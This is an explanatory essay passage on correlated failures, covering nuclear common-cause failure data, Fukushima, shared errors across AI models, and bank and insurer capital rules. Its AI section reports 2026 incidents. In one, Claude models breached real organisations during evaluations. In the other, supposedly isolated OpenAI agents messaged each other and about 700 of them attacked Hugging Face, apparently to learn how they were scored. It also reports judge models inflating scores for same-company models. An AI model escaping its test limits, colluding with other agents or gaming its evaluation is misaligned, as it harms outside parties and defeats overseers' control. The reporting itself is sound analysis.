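A fourth pump would make a total failure 100 times less likely if the pumps failed independently, but with shared causes it only halves the risk.

### Has the shared risk fallen?

Analysts use the general estimate of 0.0205 as a *prior*, a starting point that they adjust with data on a particular kind of component. Ma and Kvarfordt report that the estimate was 0.041 with data from 1991 to 2005 and fell by half, to 0.0205, with data from 1997 to 2015.

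A change of method may explain much of this. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) gives two other estimates. The first, 0.026, used data from 1991 to 2007. The laboratory published it but kept using 0.041 in its software. Two extra years of data could hardly have reduced the figure from 0.041 to 0.026. The second estimate, 0.0175, used data from 1995 to 2005 and essentially the same method as the new prior, so the figure has risen slightly under that method.

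Common-cause events at US plants fell from about 33 a year between 1997 and 2001 (164 events in five years) to about 3 a year between 2017 and 2020 (13 events in four years). But α₂ is a ratio, so it stays the same if single failures fall just as fast.

The general figure also averages over very different equipment. In a 2026 conference paper, *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues compare it with priors for particular causes and types of component. Priors for environmental causes are two to three times higher than the general one, and those for design errors are 40 to 80 percent higher. Priors for strainers, which filter debris out of cooling water, are also two to three times higher, while those for pumps and generators are 40 to 70 percent lower. This makes sense because a mass of sea grass can clog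 every strainer at once, while many pump faults affect only one pump.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues prefer the factors by component type to those by cause, and the NRC handbook takes the same view. One reason in the handbook is that a design flaw might disable every component whenever it occurs but hardly affect the factor for design errors because it has rarely occurred. That factor could then be far too low for a plant that has the flaw.

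Even the better estimates are imprecise. Ma and Kvarfordt count 4 common-cause events and about 340 independent failures among motor-driven pumps that failed to start, using data from 2006 to 2020. Their average estimate of α₂ is 0.011, with a 90 percent range from 0.0017 to 0.026. Across that range, the shared risk in the two-pump example could be from about a sixth of the risk from coincidence to more than two and a half times that risk.

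Some equipment has almost no failures to count. Only five US reactors have two or more steam-driven pumps in their auxiliary feedwater systems, which supply water to cool the reactor when the normal supply fails. Those pumps had no common-cause events and at most one independent failure in 15 years, so the estimates for them barely differ from the prior. Ma, Zhang and colleagues expect this problem to grow as failures become rarer, and think analysts may need a new method.

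The next update, on data from 2011 to 2025, does not seem to have appeared yet. In July 2026, Ma, Zhang and colleagues still described it as planned. Idaho National Laboratory's results page, *CCF Parameter Estimates*, lists nothing newer than the 2020 estimates, but the page is marked as last updated in May 2024.

### Asking experts

When there are too few failures to count, an analyst has to rely on judgement, for example by asking an expert how likely the second system is to fail if the first one has. If each system fails 1 percent of the time and the expert says 10 percent, the correlation is (0.10 − 0.01)/0.99 = 0.09. But an answer of 2 percent would give 0.01 and an answer of 30 percent would give 0.29, and without data it is hard to tell which answer is right. Asking more experts helps little if they all learned from the same few accidents.

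The nuclear estimates also involve a good deal of judgement. Degonish lists six common-cause events for emergency diesel generators at US plants from 2006 to 2020, compared with about 497 independent failures. In one event, a single generator failed, and analysts judged that four others were each 10 percent of the way to failure. For a pair of generators, they count this event as 0.046 of a joint failure. The six events together count as about two and a half joint failures.

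Data have corrected at least one of these judgements, which would have gone unchallenged in a field without a database. When analysts estimate the risk to a large group from events in a smaller one, they need the chance that the same cause would also have disabled each extra component. They used to set this as high as 0.85. Ma and Kvarfordt report that the 2003 update lowered it to 0.5 because the earlier value had proved far too cautious.

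### Listing what systems share

An analyst can look for shared causes before anything has failed. She lists each system's parts, software, suppliers, power supply, location, maintenance crew and design assumptions. She then marks everything that appears under more than one system and works out what would happen if it failed. The list should go beyond direct suppliers, because two suppliers may buy the same part from a third. It should also include people and procedures, because Chatri and colleagues found that complete common-cause failures come mainly from human actions in design or operation, not from manufacturing faults.

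An analyst can use a list of shared causes to estimate the chance of joint failure even if the systems have never failed together. Suppose two systems each fail 1 percent of the time, and both depend on a power supply that fails 0.2 percent of the time. The chance of losing both is then at least 0.2 percent, 20 times what it would be if they failed independently. To calculate this minimum, the analyst needs data only on the power supply, which may be available from thousands of other places that use it.

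Lists of shared parts can easily be incomplete, because systems that look different can contain the same parts. Many nuclear plants have one feedwater pump driven by an electric motor and another driven by a steam turbine, so that a power cut can't stop both. But at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee in 1998, the packing that seals the pump shaft failed on both kinds.

Analysts also leave out links that they know exist. US records cover one reactor at a time, although neighbouring reactors often share a design and a maintenance programme. In a preliminary review of 341 common-cause events, the NRC found that about 10 percent involved similar components at more than one reactor. While it works on better estimates, it tells analysts to multiply the usual factors by 0.1 when they consider such links. Its standard models omit common-cause failures across different systems in the same reactor, and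 the NRC acknowledges in the handbook that this understates the risk.

### The generators at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside power supply to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The emergency diesel generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site, and only one of the plant's 13 generators could still supply power. Three of the six reactors melted down. The surviving generator, which was air-cooled and stood on higher ground, kept two of the other reactors safe.

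No one could have predicted this from records of generator failures. The six US events that Degonish lists came from faulty procedures, maintenance, design, manufacture and parts, and none came from a flood. More start-up tests would not have helped either, because plants do not run these tests with the generators flooded by seawater. Some of the generators stayed dry but were lost because the water ruined the electrical equipment that connected them to the plant. Under the fourth criterion for the US database, analysts might not count those as generator failures.

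The NRC's handbook has a separate volume for external events, such as earthquakes, floods and hurricanes. For floods, nuclear analysts estimate how often water will reach a given height and then work out which equipment it would disable, rather than relying on component records. The second step is easier, and it would have exposed the danger at Fukushima, where most of the generators were in basements near the sea.

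The first step is harder, because the worst flood may be higher than any in the records. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 metres, and the one that came was more than twice as high. But in 2008 TEPCO had calculated, from a government assessment of earthquake risk, that a wave could reach 15.7 metres at the site. It did not strengthen the plant's defences in time. TEPCO could have learned more about the risk of losing all the generators together from that calculation and a floor plan than from any number of generator tests.

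### When nothing has failed together

When one pump of a pair fails, the plant usually tests the other and finds that it works. The NRC handbook tells analysts not to treat this as evidence that the shared risk is low. The second pump will probably work whether or not the pumps share causes of failure. In the two-pump example, it would work 97 percent of the time if they do and 99 percent of the time if they are independent.

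A longer record helps little. Over 1,000 uses, the chance of no joint failure is 90 percent if the pumps are independent and 74 percent if α₂ is 0.0205. An analyst who first thought the two possibilities equally likely should put the chance of independence at 55 percent after 1,000 uses without a joint failure. After 10,000, she could raise it to 88 percent, but few safety systems are ever used that many times. Even then, the record would be evidence only against shared causes that can arise in ordinary use.

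A record with no joint failures sets an upper limit on the risk of one. As a rule of thumb, after n uses without a joint failure, an analyst can be 95 percent confident that the chance of one per use is below 3/n. For 1,000 uses that limit is 0.3 percent, which still allows a correlation of about 0.3. Comparing batches or yearly rates adds little when there are hardly any failures, and an expert's estimate sets neither an upper nor a lower limit.

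The list of shared parts can provide a lower bound on the chance of a joint failure, and the record of past uses can provide an upper bound. If the two systems with the shared power supply have gone through 1,000 uses without failing together, the chance of losing both is probably between 0.2 and 0.3 percent, at least 20 times the figure for independent systems. The upper bound applies only to conditions like those of the 1,000 uses. At Fukushima, such a bound would not have covered a 14-metre wave.

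## How often do AI systems fail together?

Joint failures are much easier to study in software than in nuclear plants, because researchers can run a program a million times and count the failures. Knight and Leveson (1986) did this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They were testing *N-version programming*, in which several people write the same program separately and a majority vote of the programs decides each output. The method depends on the programs rarely failing on the same input.

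Knight and Leveson had twenty-seven students at two American universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read radar data, check fifteen geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more cases and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

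### Testing for independence

To find out whether the programs failed together more often than chance would explain, Knight and Leveson compared the number of joint failures with the number that independent programs would produce:

1. Take each program's own failure rate, pᵢ. If failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given case, P₀, is the product of all the (1 − pᵢ).
2. The chance that exactly one program fails, P₁, is the sum, over all the programs, of the chance that this program fails and all the others succeed.
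3. The chance that two or more fail is P = 1 − P₀ − P₁. Over T cases, independent programs would produce TP joint failures on average, with a standard deviation of √(TP(1 − P)).
4. The test statistic z is the observed number of joint failures minus the expected number, divided by that standard deviation. Independent programs would give a z above 2.33 only 1 percent of the time.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with coding agents, which are language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) running in software that lets them write, test and correct code. They gave the original specification to 69 set-ups, which covered five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of these, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests.

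| | Students | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested on a million cases | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Cases in which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected number of such cases, if independent | about 127 | 115 |
| z | 100.5 | 29.2 |

Neither group's failures were independent. z measures how strong the evidence for this is, not how closely the failures are linked. With ten million cases instead of one million, z would be about three times as large for the same programs.

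The agents failed together 3.7 times as often as expected by chance, and even this ratio understates how strongly their failures are linked. About three-quarters of the 115 expected joint failures involve the worst program, which failed so often that its failures would often have coincided with another program's by chance. Among the other 47 programs, about 30 joint failures would be expected if failures were independent, but at least 419 occurred.

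The statistic also counts each shared failure once, no matter how many programs fail on that case. Of the 48 programs, 21 failed at least once, and these form 210 pairs. Ron and colleagues report that in 121 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. That is possible only if 16 of the 21 all failed on the same set of inputs. Those 16 include programs in all three languages. No more than eight of the students' programs ever failed on the same case.

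### Hard or ambiguous?

Most of the agents' failures come from two conditions about whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle may contain them. If three points lie almost in a line, with the outer two 4 kilometres apart and the middle one 100 metres off the line, a circle with a radius of 2 kilometres covers them. The circle that passes through all three has a radius of about 20 kilometres.

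Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That seems right for two other conditions, where the specification does not settle how to compare nearly equal angles. But the circle conditions are clear, and the difficulty is in the geometry. Knight and Leveson likewise thought that none of their students' shared faults came from an ambiguity in the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different results when a computer rounds numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line.

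A clearer specification would remove the angle errors but not the circle errors. To find the circle errors, a tester would have to think of testing points that lie almost in a line.

About half of the faults in the students' programs affected two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that ordinary testing may be better at catching unusual mistakes than common misconceptions. If so, testing makes each program more reliable, but other programs share a larger fraction of its remaining failures. Coding agents have another shared cause of failure, because their models learned from much of the same published code and text.

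### Votes still help, up to a point

Ron and colleagues also tried all 17,296 possible votes of three programs. Over the million cases, a single program failed 387 times on average, and a vote failed 131 times. If failures had been independent, the average vote would have failed about 0.3 times. 68 percent of the votes never failed, compared with 56 percent of the single programs.

Much of the improvement comes from outvoting one bad program, which accounts for more than half of the 48 programs' failures. Without that program, the average single program fails 173 times and the average vote fails somewhere between 112 and 140 times. Voting therefore protects well against an unusually poor program but only weakly against a mistake that many programs share. None of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex system failed, so a user who knew to pick Codex would not have needed a vote.

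One specification is a narrow basis for conclusions about software in general. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt, and discarded solutions that failed basic tests.

The chance baseline applies to pairs of programs. If two programs each fail 4 of 10 tests, independent failures would overlap on 4 × 4/10 = 1.6 tests on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Two programs that fail the same four tests are 3 standard deviations above chance. The average across all pairs was 2.04 standard deviations above chance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7 with ten tests. For extreme inputs, such as the largest ones a problem allows, the average was 3.39. Most of that increase comes from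 having about twice as many tests of this kind, because the correlation rises only to just under 0.8.

Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was only 24 percent. Mixing languages helped a little, and mixing prompts made almost no difference.

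No combination of models was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98. The best pair scored 0.97. The twelve models did not include the largest available, so these exact figures may not hold for today's strongest systems.

Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 patterns, but most used the same mistaken shortcut. Two programs can share a fault and still fail on different tests, so a count of joint failures will miss some shared faults.

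### The same wrong answer

Exam questions allow comparisons between far more models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used published answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models pick the same answer when both are wrong. This excludes the many questions on which two good models agree because both are right.

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same answer when both wrong | Chance baseline |
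|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The baselines differ because the HELM questions have three wrong answers each, while most of the Hugging Face questions have nine. On the Hugging Face questions, two models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same basic architecture about 8 points more often. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their measure adjusts for each model's accuracy and accounts for the probability the model gives each answer.

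Both groups found that shared errors matter when one model marks another's work. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is marking will count the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, and that several gave especially inflated scores to models from their own company.

The chance baseline assumes that models that get a question wrong choose randomly among the wrong answers. But exam writers try to include a tempting wrong answer. If 75 percent of the models that erred on each HELM question chose the same wrong answer, and the rest split evenly between the other two, two models that both erred would agree 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59 percent of the time, even if they chose independently. Tempting answers could explain nearly all of the 60 percent agreement. They can't easily explain why models from the same company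 agree more than others, since every model answered the same questions.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by 20 firms that each ranked the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings were unrelated, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Not all of these rejections were mistakes, because firms that ranked everyone perfectly would all reject the same 75 percent. The harm is that when one model underrates a qualified applicant, the other firms' models may do the same.

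Copies of a single model make even more similar errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents forecast the answers to 50 questions. The correlation between the errors of two copies of the same model averaged 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama models to 0.83 for Mistral. By the formula for the effective number, ten such copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten honest copies was right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than the 70.2 percent for a single agent.

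### Shared flaws or hard questions?

Two models can also fail together just because some questions are harder than others. Suppose each model answers 80 percent of questions correctly. Half of the questions are easy, and both models always get them right. On the hard half, each has a 60 percent chance of being right, independently of the other. Both are then wrong on 8 percent of all questions, instead of the 4 percent we would expect if their errors were independent across all questions, and their errors have a correlation of 0.25.

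*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards with a baseline that estimates each question's difficulty. Most of the excess correlations shrank substantially, and some turned slightly negative.

That does not prove that the models are independent, because the difficulty estimates come from the same models. If they all learned the same false fact, a question about it will look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared independent. When they added models from other companies, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared, because the other models got some of the "hard" questions right. Jo and colleagues conclude that they can't tell from these experiments how much of the correlation is due to difficulty and how much to shared flaws. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any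 pattern of joint failure.

The right baseline depends on the decision. A hospital that uses one model to check another needs to know how often both are wrong, whether or not the case was hard, so the total correlation is the relevant one. But if the hospital is considering a checker from a different developer, it needs to know why the models fail together. The new checker's training data may not have the same flaw, but the checker will face the same hard cases.

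### Three forecasters and 568 questions

The same problem affects a result about forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 already decided questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and Spiro concluded that the models were in effect "a single oracle with noise".

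The models may have learned some of the answers in training, since the questions went back as far as 2019. Spiro flagged the questions on which all three were right and extremely confident, about 27 percent of the total. Without them, the average correlation was 0.78, almost the same as before. This check can't detect answers that only one or two of the models had learned, but leaked answers don't seem to be the main reason for the correlation.

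A larger difficulty is that zero is the wrong baseline for unrelated forecasts, because every model's error is measured against the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters each toss a coin to choose between 30 and 70 percent, and half of the questions turn out "yes". Their forecasts are unrelated, but their errors have a correlation of 0.86, since both are too low whenever the answer is yes and too high whenever it is no. A correlation of 0.77 therefore allows for much more independence than it seems to.

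Spiro compares his figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the comparison is valid only if the human errors were calculated in the same way and on similarly uncertain questions. Checking the yes and no questions separately would be a better test.

The same data contain some better evidence of a shared flaw. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so averaging their forecasts would not remove the bias. Spiro found no clear sign that human forecasters on Metaculus had absorbed the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared, though his sample of 179 questions was too small to rule this out.

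### Predicting which models fail together

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to use the way models write to predict which ones are likely to fail together. They collected about 190,000 answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, then used compression to measure the distance between each pair of models. A compression program shortens text by finding repeated patterns, so if two models write in similar ways, their answers take up less space compressed together than apart. They removed the part of the distance that came only from how often each character appeared.

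They then compared the distances with how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks, including tests of mathematics and graduate-level science. Their chance baseline accounts for how often the other 36 models chose each wrong answer. It adjusts for popular wrong answers more directly than the other baselines in these studies, but it would hide a flaw that all 38 models share.

Pairs of models that were further apart failed together less. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the greatest possible agreement on wrong answers, the average was 0.167 for the closest pairs and 0.086 for the most distant, so even the most distant pairs failed together more than chance would explain. The relationship held on all ten benchmarks, but it was weak. After adjusting for the models' ability and the meaning of their answers, the correlation between the pairs' rankings by distance and by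 shared failure was −0.22, which leaves about 95 percent of the variation unexplained. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing distant models makes a group more reliable.

Theory suggests that learning from the same data is one reason models from different developers might share failures. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, consider several models that learn from one dataset. Suppose a lender's models learn from 1,000 past applicants, and 1 in 1,000 applicants belongs to an unusual group that repays its loans. There is a 37 percent chance that the data contain nobody from that group, in which case all the models may reject its members, however many models there are. With three separate datasets of that size, the chance that all of them lack the group is 5 percent. A single dataset would need about 3,000 applicants to give the same protection.

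### Two incidents in 2026

Wrong answers in a test don't usually hurt anyone, but two incidents in 2026 involved AI systems that broke into other organisations' computers.

In one case, a fault in a testing firm's environment let models from several developers reach outside systems. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. As with the flood at Fukushima, the main shared cause was outside the systems that failed, here in the test environment. Separately built test environments would protect against a fault like this, but using models from different developers does not.

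The other incident involved only OpenAI's agents. In July, agents in one of the company's cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation organisation METR investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the evaluation scored them.

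The attack by 700 of the 1,200 agents is a single observation for estimating how often such attacks happen, so it doesn't mean that an agent of this kind has a 58 percent chance of attacking something. The agents had a similar design and the same task, so they may all have been inclined to attack. But they were also in contact, so the attack could have started with a few agents and spread to the rest. Isolating the agents would have prevented most of the harm only if the attack mostly spread this way. The count alone can't show whether it did, but running the same agents without contact could.

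### From wrong answers to severe harms

None of these studies measures how closely severe harms from different AI systems are correlated. The models got a substantial share of the test questions wrong, while severe harms should be rare. A correlation between common errors doesn't carry over to rare ones. If the 0.68 from the prediction-market experiment applied to harms that each copy causes once in 10,000 uses, then whenever one copy caused harm, another copy in the same situation would have a 68 percent chance of causing it too. Forecasts on 50 questions can't show whether that is true.

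Whether a wrong answer causes harm also depends on the checks around each system. Two models may give the same bad medical advice, but a doctor who reviews one model's answers can catch the error before it harms that model's patients. Two models with unrelated errors can still cause harm together if they depend on the same faulty safeguard or test environment.

The general pattern probably carries over. Copies of one model are far from independent, and models from different developers are more independent but still share many mistakes. A developer that claims two models will back each other up should therefore have to show it, ideally with tests on the kind of task where failure would matter.

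Such tests can reveal dependence, but they can hardly prove independence when failures are very rare, as with pumps in nuclear plants. Butler and Finelli made this argument about software on which lives depend in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If two systems each cause a severe harm once in 100,000 uses, a developer would need 30 billion uses without a joint failure to confirm by the 3/n rule that they are independent.

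## How do banks and insurers limit losses that could arrive at once?

A recession hurts nearly all of a bank's borrowers, so banks hold *capital* rather than try to show that their borrowers are independent. Capital is mostly shareholders' money, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. How much capital a bank needs depends heavily on how closely its borrowers' fortunes are linked.

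### One economy, many borrowers

The formula behind the international capital rules comes from the mathematician Oldrich Vasicek. Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, treats each borrower's financial strength as a mixture of two things, the state of the economy and the borrower's own luck:

1. Borrower i's strength is Xᵢ = √ρ·Y + √(1 − ρ)·Zᵢ. Y is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and Zᵢ is the borrower's own luck. Each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Here ρ is the asset correlation, not the default correlation.
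2. The borrower defaults if Xᵢ falls below a threshold. Let N(x) be the chance that a number drawn from this bell curve is below x, and let N⁻¹ reverse the calculation. If each loan has a probability p of default, the threshold is N⁻¹(p). For p = 1 percent, it is −2.326.
3. For any given state of the economy, borrowers default independently. In a very large pool their luck averages out, so the share that defaults is N((N⁻¹(p) − √ρ·Y)/√(1 − ρ)).
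4. The economy is worse than Y = −3.09 in only one year in 1,000. Putting that value into the formula gives the default rate that the pool reaches once in 1,000 years:

default rate = N((N⁻¹(p) + 3.09√ρ)/√(1 − ρ))

With p = 1 percent and ρ = 0.20, the number in the outer brackets is (−2.326 + 3.09 × 0.447)/0.894 = −1.056, and the default rate is 14.6 percent. With ρ = 0.05, the default rate is 4.7 percent. If the borrowers were independent, it would be 1 percent, as in any other year.

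The average default rate is 1 percent in all three cases, so a bank could easily mistake one for another in ordinary years. If the true correlation were 0.20, a bank that had prepared for a default rate of 4.7 percent would have a higher rate about once in 31 years instead of once in 1,000.

Lending to more borrowers barely limits losses that arrive at once. By Vasicek's adjustment for smaller pools, 100 equal loans with a correlation of 0.20 would reach a default rate of about 15.1 percent once in 1,000 years, compared with 14.6 percent for an unlimited number of loans.

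A bell curve would also badly understate the risk of very large total losses. In Vasicek's example, with a correlation of 0.4, a lender that wants to fail only once in 1,000 years needs capital of 11 times the standard deviation of its losses. If total losses followed a bell curve, 3.1 times would be enough.

### Who chooses the correlation?

Under the international rules, banks may estimate each borrower's chance of default, but supervisors set the correlation. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) describes how the committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, chose the correlation values.

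For companies, the committee used default records from supervisors in the G10, a group of rich countries. It set the correlation from 0.12 for the riskiest borrowers to 0.24 for the safest, reasoning that a weak company is more likely to fail because of its own problems. The correlation is up to 0.04 lower for small companies, although the committee admits that the evidence on size is inconclusive.

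For loans to individuals, the committee inferred correlations from the capital that large banks' own models recommended and from how much past losses had varied. The capital figures are a weak check on the banks, because if the banks' models shared a mistaken assumption, the official correlations could reflect it.

The current rules, the Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, multiply the correlation by 1.25 for loans to financial firms that are unregulated or have at least 100 billion dollars in assets. The table applies Vasicek's formula to loans that each have a 1 percent chance of default.

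| Borrowers | Asset correlation | Default rate reached once in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals with credit cards and similar loans | 0.04 | 4.1% |
| Individuals with mortgages | 0.15 | 11.0% |
| Larger companies | 0.19 | 14.0% |
| Large or unregulated financial firms | 0.24 | 17.6% |

To turn a default rate into capital, suppose that a bank loses 45 percent of each company loan that defaults. In the once-in-1,000-years case, it loses 0.45 × 14.0 = 6.3 percent of its lending. It should already have covered the average loss of 0.45 percent from the interest it charges, so it needs capital of about 5.9 percent. (The rules require more for loans that run longer than a year.)

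The committee chose the one-in-1,000 standard partly to leave room for errors in the banks' estimates and in the model itself.

Under the rules, the capital required for a loan depends only on that loan, not on what else the bank holds. A bank that lends only to hotels on one coast therefore needs the same capital under the formula as one with similar loans spread across a continent. The committee chose this approach because it thought a more elaborate one would be too complex for most banks and supervisors. It leaves them to correct for concentration separately.

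### Mortgage securities before 2008

A bank can also sell its loans. Before 2008, banks put thousands of American mortgages into a pool and sold the right to the payments in layers called *tranches*. The bottom tranche takes the first losses. The next one loses money only when the bottom tranche has nothing left, and the top tranche is the last to lose money. Tranching determines who bears the losses without reducing the total. The top tranche can be very safe if the mortgages rarely fail together.

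Vasicek notes that his formula can also be used to design these securities. Suppose the top tranche of a very large pool loses money only if more than 20 percent of the mortgages default. The chance of that depends on two estimates:

| Chance that one mortgage defaults | Top tranche loses money, if asset correlation is 0.05 | Top tranche loses money, if asset correlation is 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.01% | 2.3% |
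| 10% | 2.0% | 12% |

An analyst who believed the two estimates used to calculate the top left cell would consider the tranche almost riskless. The real risk is around 200 times higher if one estimate was too low, and about 1,000 times higher if both were.

A *collateralised debt obligation* (CDO) is a pool of bonds or loans that a bank has divided into tranches. Many CDOs before 2008 held middle tranches from other mortgage pools, which made their safety even more sensitive to correlation. Suppose a middle tranche takes losses once more than 10 percent of the mortgages in its pool default. With the lower pair of estimates, the chance of this is 3.8 percent. If 100 such tranches from different pools were independent, the chance of more than 20 taking losses would be practically zero.

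Each pool is already so large that the luck of individual homeowners has averaged out, so whether its tranche takes losses depends almost entirely on the economy. If every pool depends on the same economy, all 100 tranches take losses together, with a probability of 3.8 percent, so pooling them again adds no safety.

*A Principles Based Approach to Regulatory Capital for Securitisations* (2015), a consultancy paper, argues that an ordinary loan pool is usually more concentrated than the rest of a bank's lending, so its loans should be assigned a higher correlation.

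In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the forecaster Nate Silver reports that the rating agency Standard & Poor's gave CDOs with its top rating, AAA, a 0.12 percent chance of defaulting within five years. According to the agency's internal figures, he writes, about 28 percent defaulted, more than 200 times the predicted rate. This doesn't mean that investors lost 28 percent of their money, because a security can default by missing a payment.

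### Wrong correlation or wrong default rates?

The table shows that underestimating the risk of single mortgages could have done about as much damage as underestimating the correlation between them, which people often blame for this. Both probably happened. Lenders had been giving mortgages without checking borrowers' incomes, which made each loan riskier. US house prices had not fallen sharply nationwide since the 1930s, so recent records didn't show what a national fall would do. When prices did fall, selling or refinancing became harder for homeowners in every region at the same time.

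A bad economy and a pool of bad loans can both produce many defaults, so the total number of defaults in one crisis can't show whether the ratings underestimated the risk of each loan or the correlation between loans. Comparing loans made in different years helps, because they went through the same crisis. *Understanding the Subprime Mortgage Crisis* (2011), by the economists Yuliya Demyanyk and Otto Van Hemert, made this comparison and found that loan quality had worsened for six years in a row before the crisis, after adjusting for house prices and the recorded features of borrowers and loans. So the estimates of default risk for single loans were too low even apart from the fall in house prices, and correcting the correlation alone would not have made the ratings right.

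### Limits that need no correlation

Some limits don't require an estimate of correlation. International bank rules, for example, cap the amount a bank can have at risk with one client, or one group of connected clients, at 25 percent of its Tier 1 capital (the part that absorbs losses first). Between the world's most important banks, the cap is 15 percent. Clients count as connected if one controls the other, or if the failure of one would probably bring down the other.

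The rule in effect treats connected clients as perfectly correlated. A bank with 10 billion dollars of Tier 1 capital can lose at most 2.5 billion if a whole group repays nothing.

Such a cap also deals with uneven loan sizes, which a count of loans can hide. Vasicek describes a real bank portfolio of 479 loans, the largest of which made up 8.7 percent of the total. By his measure of concentration, the portfolio was only as diversified as one of 26 equal loans.

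But the cap would not have prevented the 2008 financial crisis. Two homeowners in the same city are not connected clients, since neither controls the other and one's failure would not bankrupt the other. A bank can stay far below the limit for every client and still lose most of its capital when house prices fall.

Insurers estimate the losses that could arrive at once by imagining a particular disaster, finding every policy that would have to pay, and adding up the claims. Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers share large risks, gives its members a set of such disasters, including hurricanes and earthquakes, and has them report what each would cost. SNSF's *Why insurers rely on basic research to understand tomorrow’s risks* describes a team at Zurich Insurance Group that adds up exposures to natural and man-made disasters across the company's worldwide business outside life insurance.

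Suppose an insurer has 2,000 policies on buildings along one stretch of coast and expects a severe hurricane to cost it an average of $300,000 on each, or $600 million in total. If it can afford to lose only $400 million, it has to sell fewer policies there or pay a *reinsurer*, a company that insures insurers, to take part of the loss. It needs a good estimate of the damage, but it doesn't have to know how likely the hurricane is or how correlated past claims were.

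A list of disasters gives no protection from one that nobody thought to include, as happened with the flood at Fukushima. Similarly, the Basel Committee's rules require banks that use Vasicek's formula to run stress tests on events that could hurt their borrowers. In 2006, a bank could have tested how much it would lose if house prices fell 30 percent everywhere, even if its model put the probability of that near zero.

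### Adding up an insurer's risks

European insurers also have to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Under the EU's Solvency II rules, an insurer that uses the standard formula first works out a one-in-200-year loss for each main kind of risk, such as falling investments or claims on property. It then combines them with a table of correlations that the law prescribes. For two risks with losses A and B, the combined loss is:

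√(A² + B² + 2ρAB)

The prescribed correlation between investment losses and losses on non-life insurance is 0.25. If each could cost an insurer 100 million euros, the formula gives 158 million. It would give 141 million if the correlation were 0, and the full 200 million if it were 1.

The formula works well when losses follow a bell curve, but it can fail when large losses are rare and arrive together, even if the correlation is right. Suppose each of the two risks has a 4 percent chance of costing 100 million in a year and otherwise costs nothing, and there is a 1.12 percent chance that both strike in the same year. Their correlation is (0.0112 − 0.04²)/(0.04 × 0.96) = 0.25, as the rule assumes. But a loss of 200 million happens about once in 89 years, so the insurer needs the full 200 million to meet the one-in-200 standard, 42 million more than the 158 million the formula gives. A regulator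 can allow for this by prescribing a correlation higher than the measured one, though in this example it would have to be 1.

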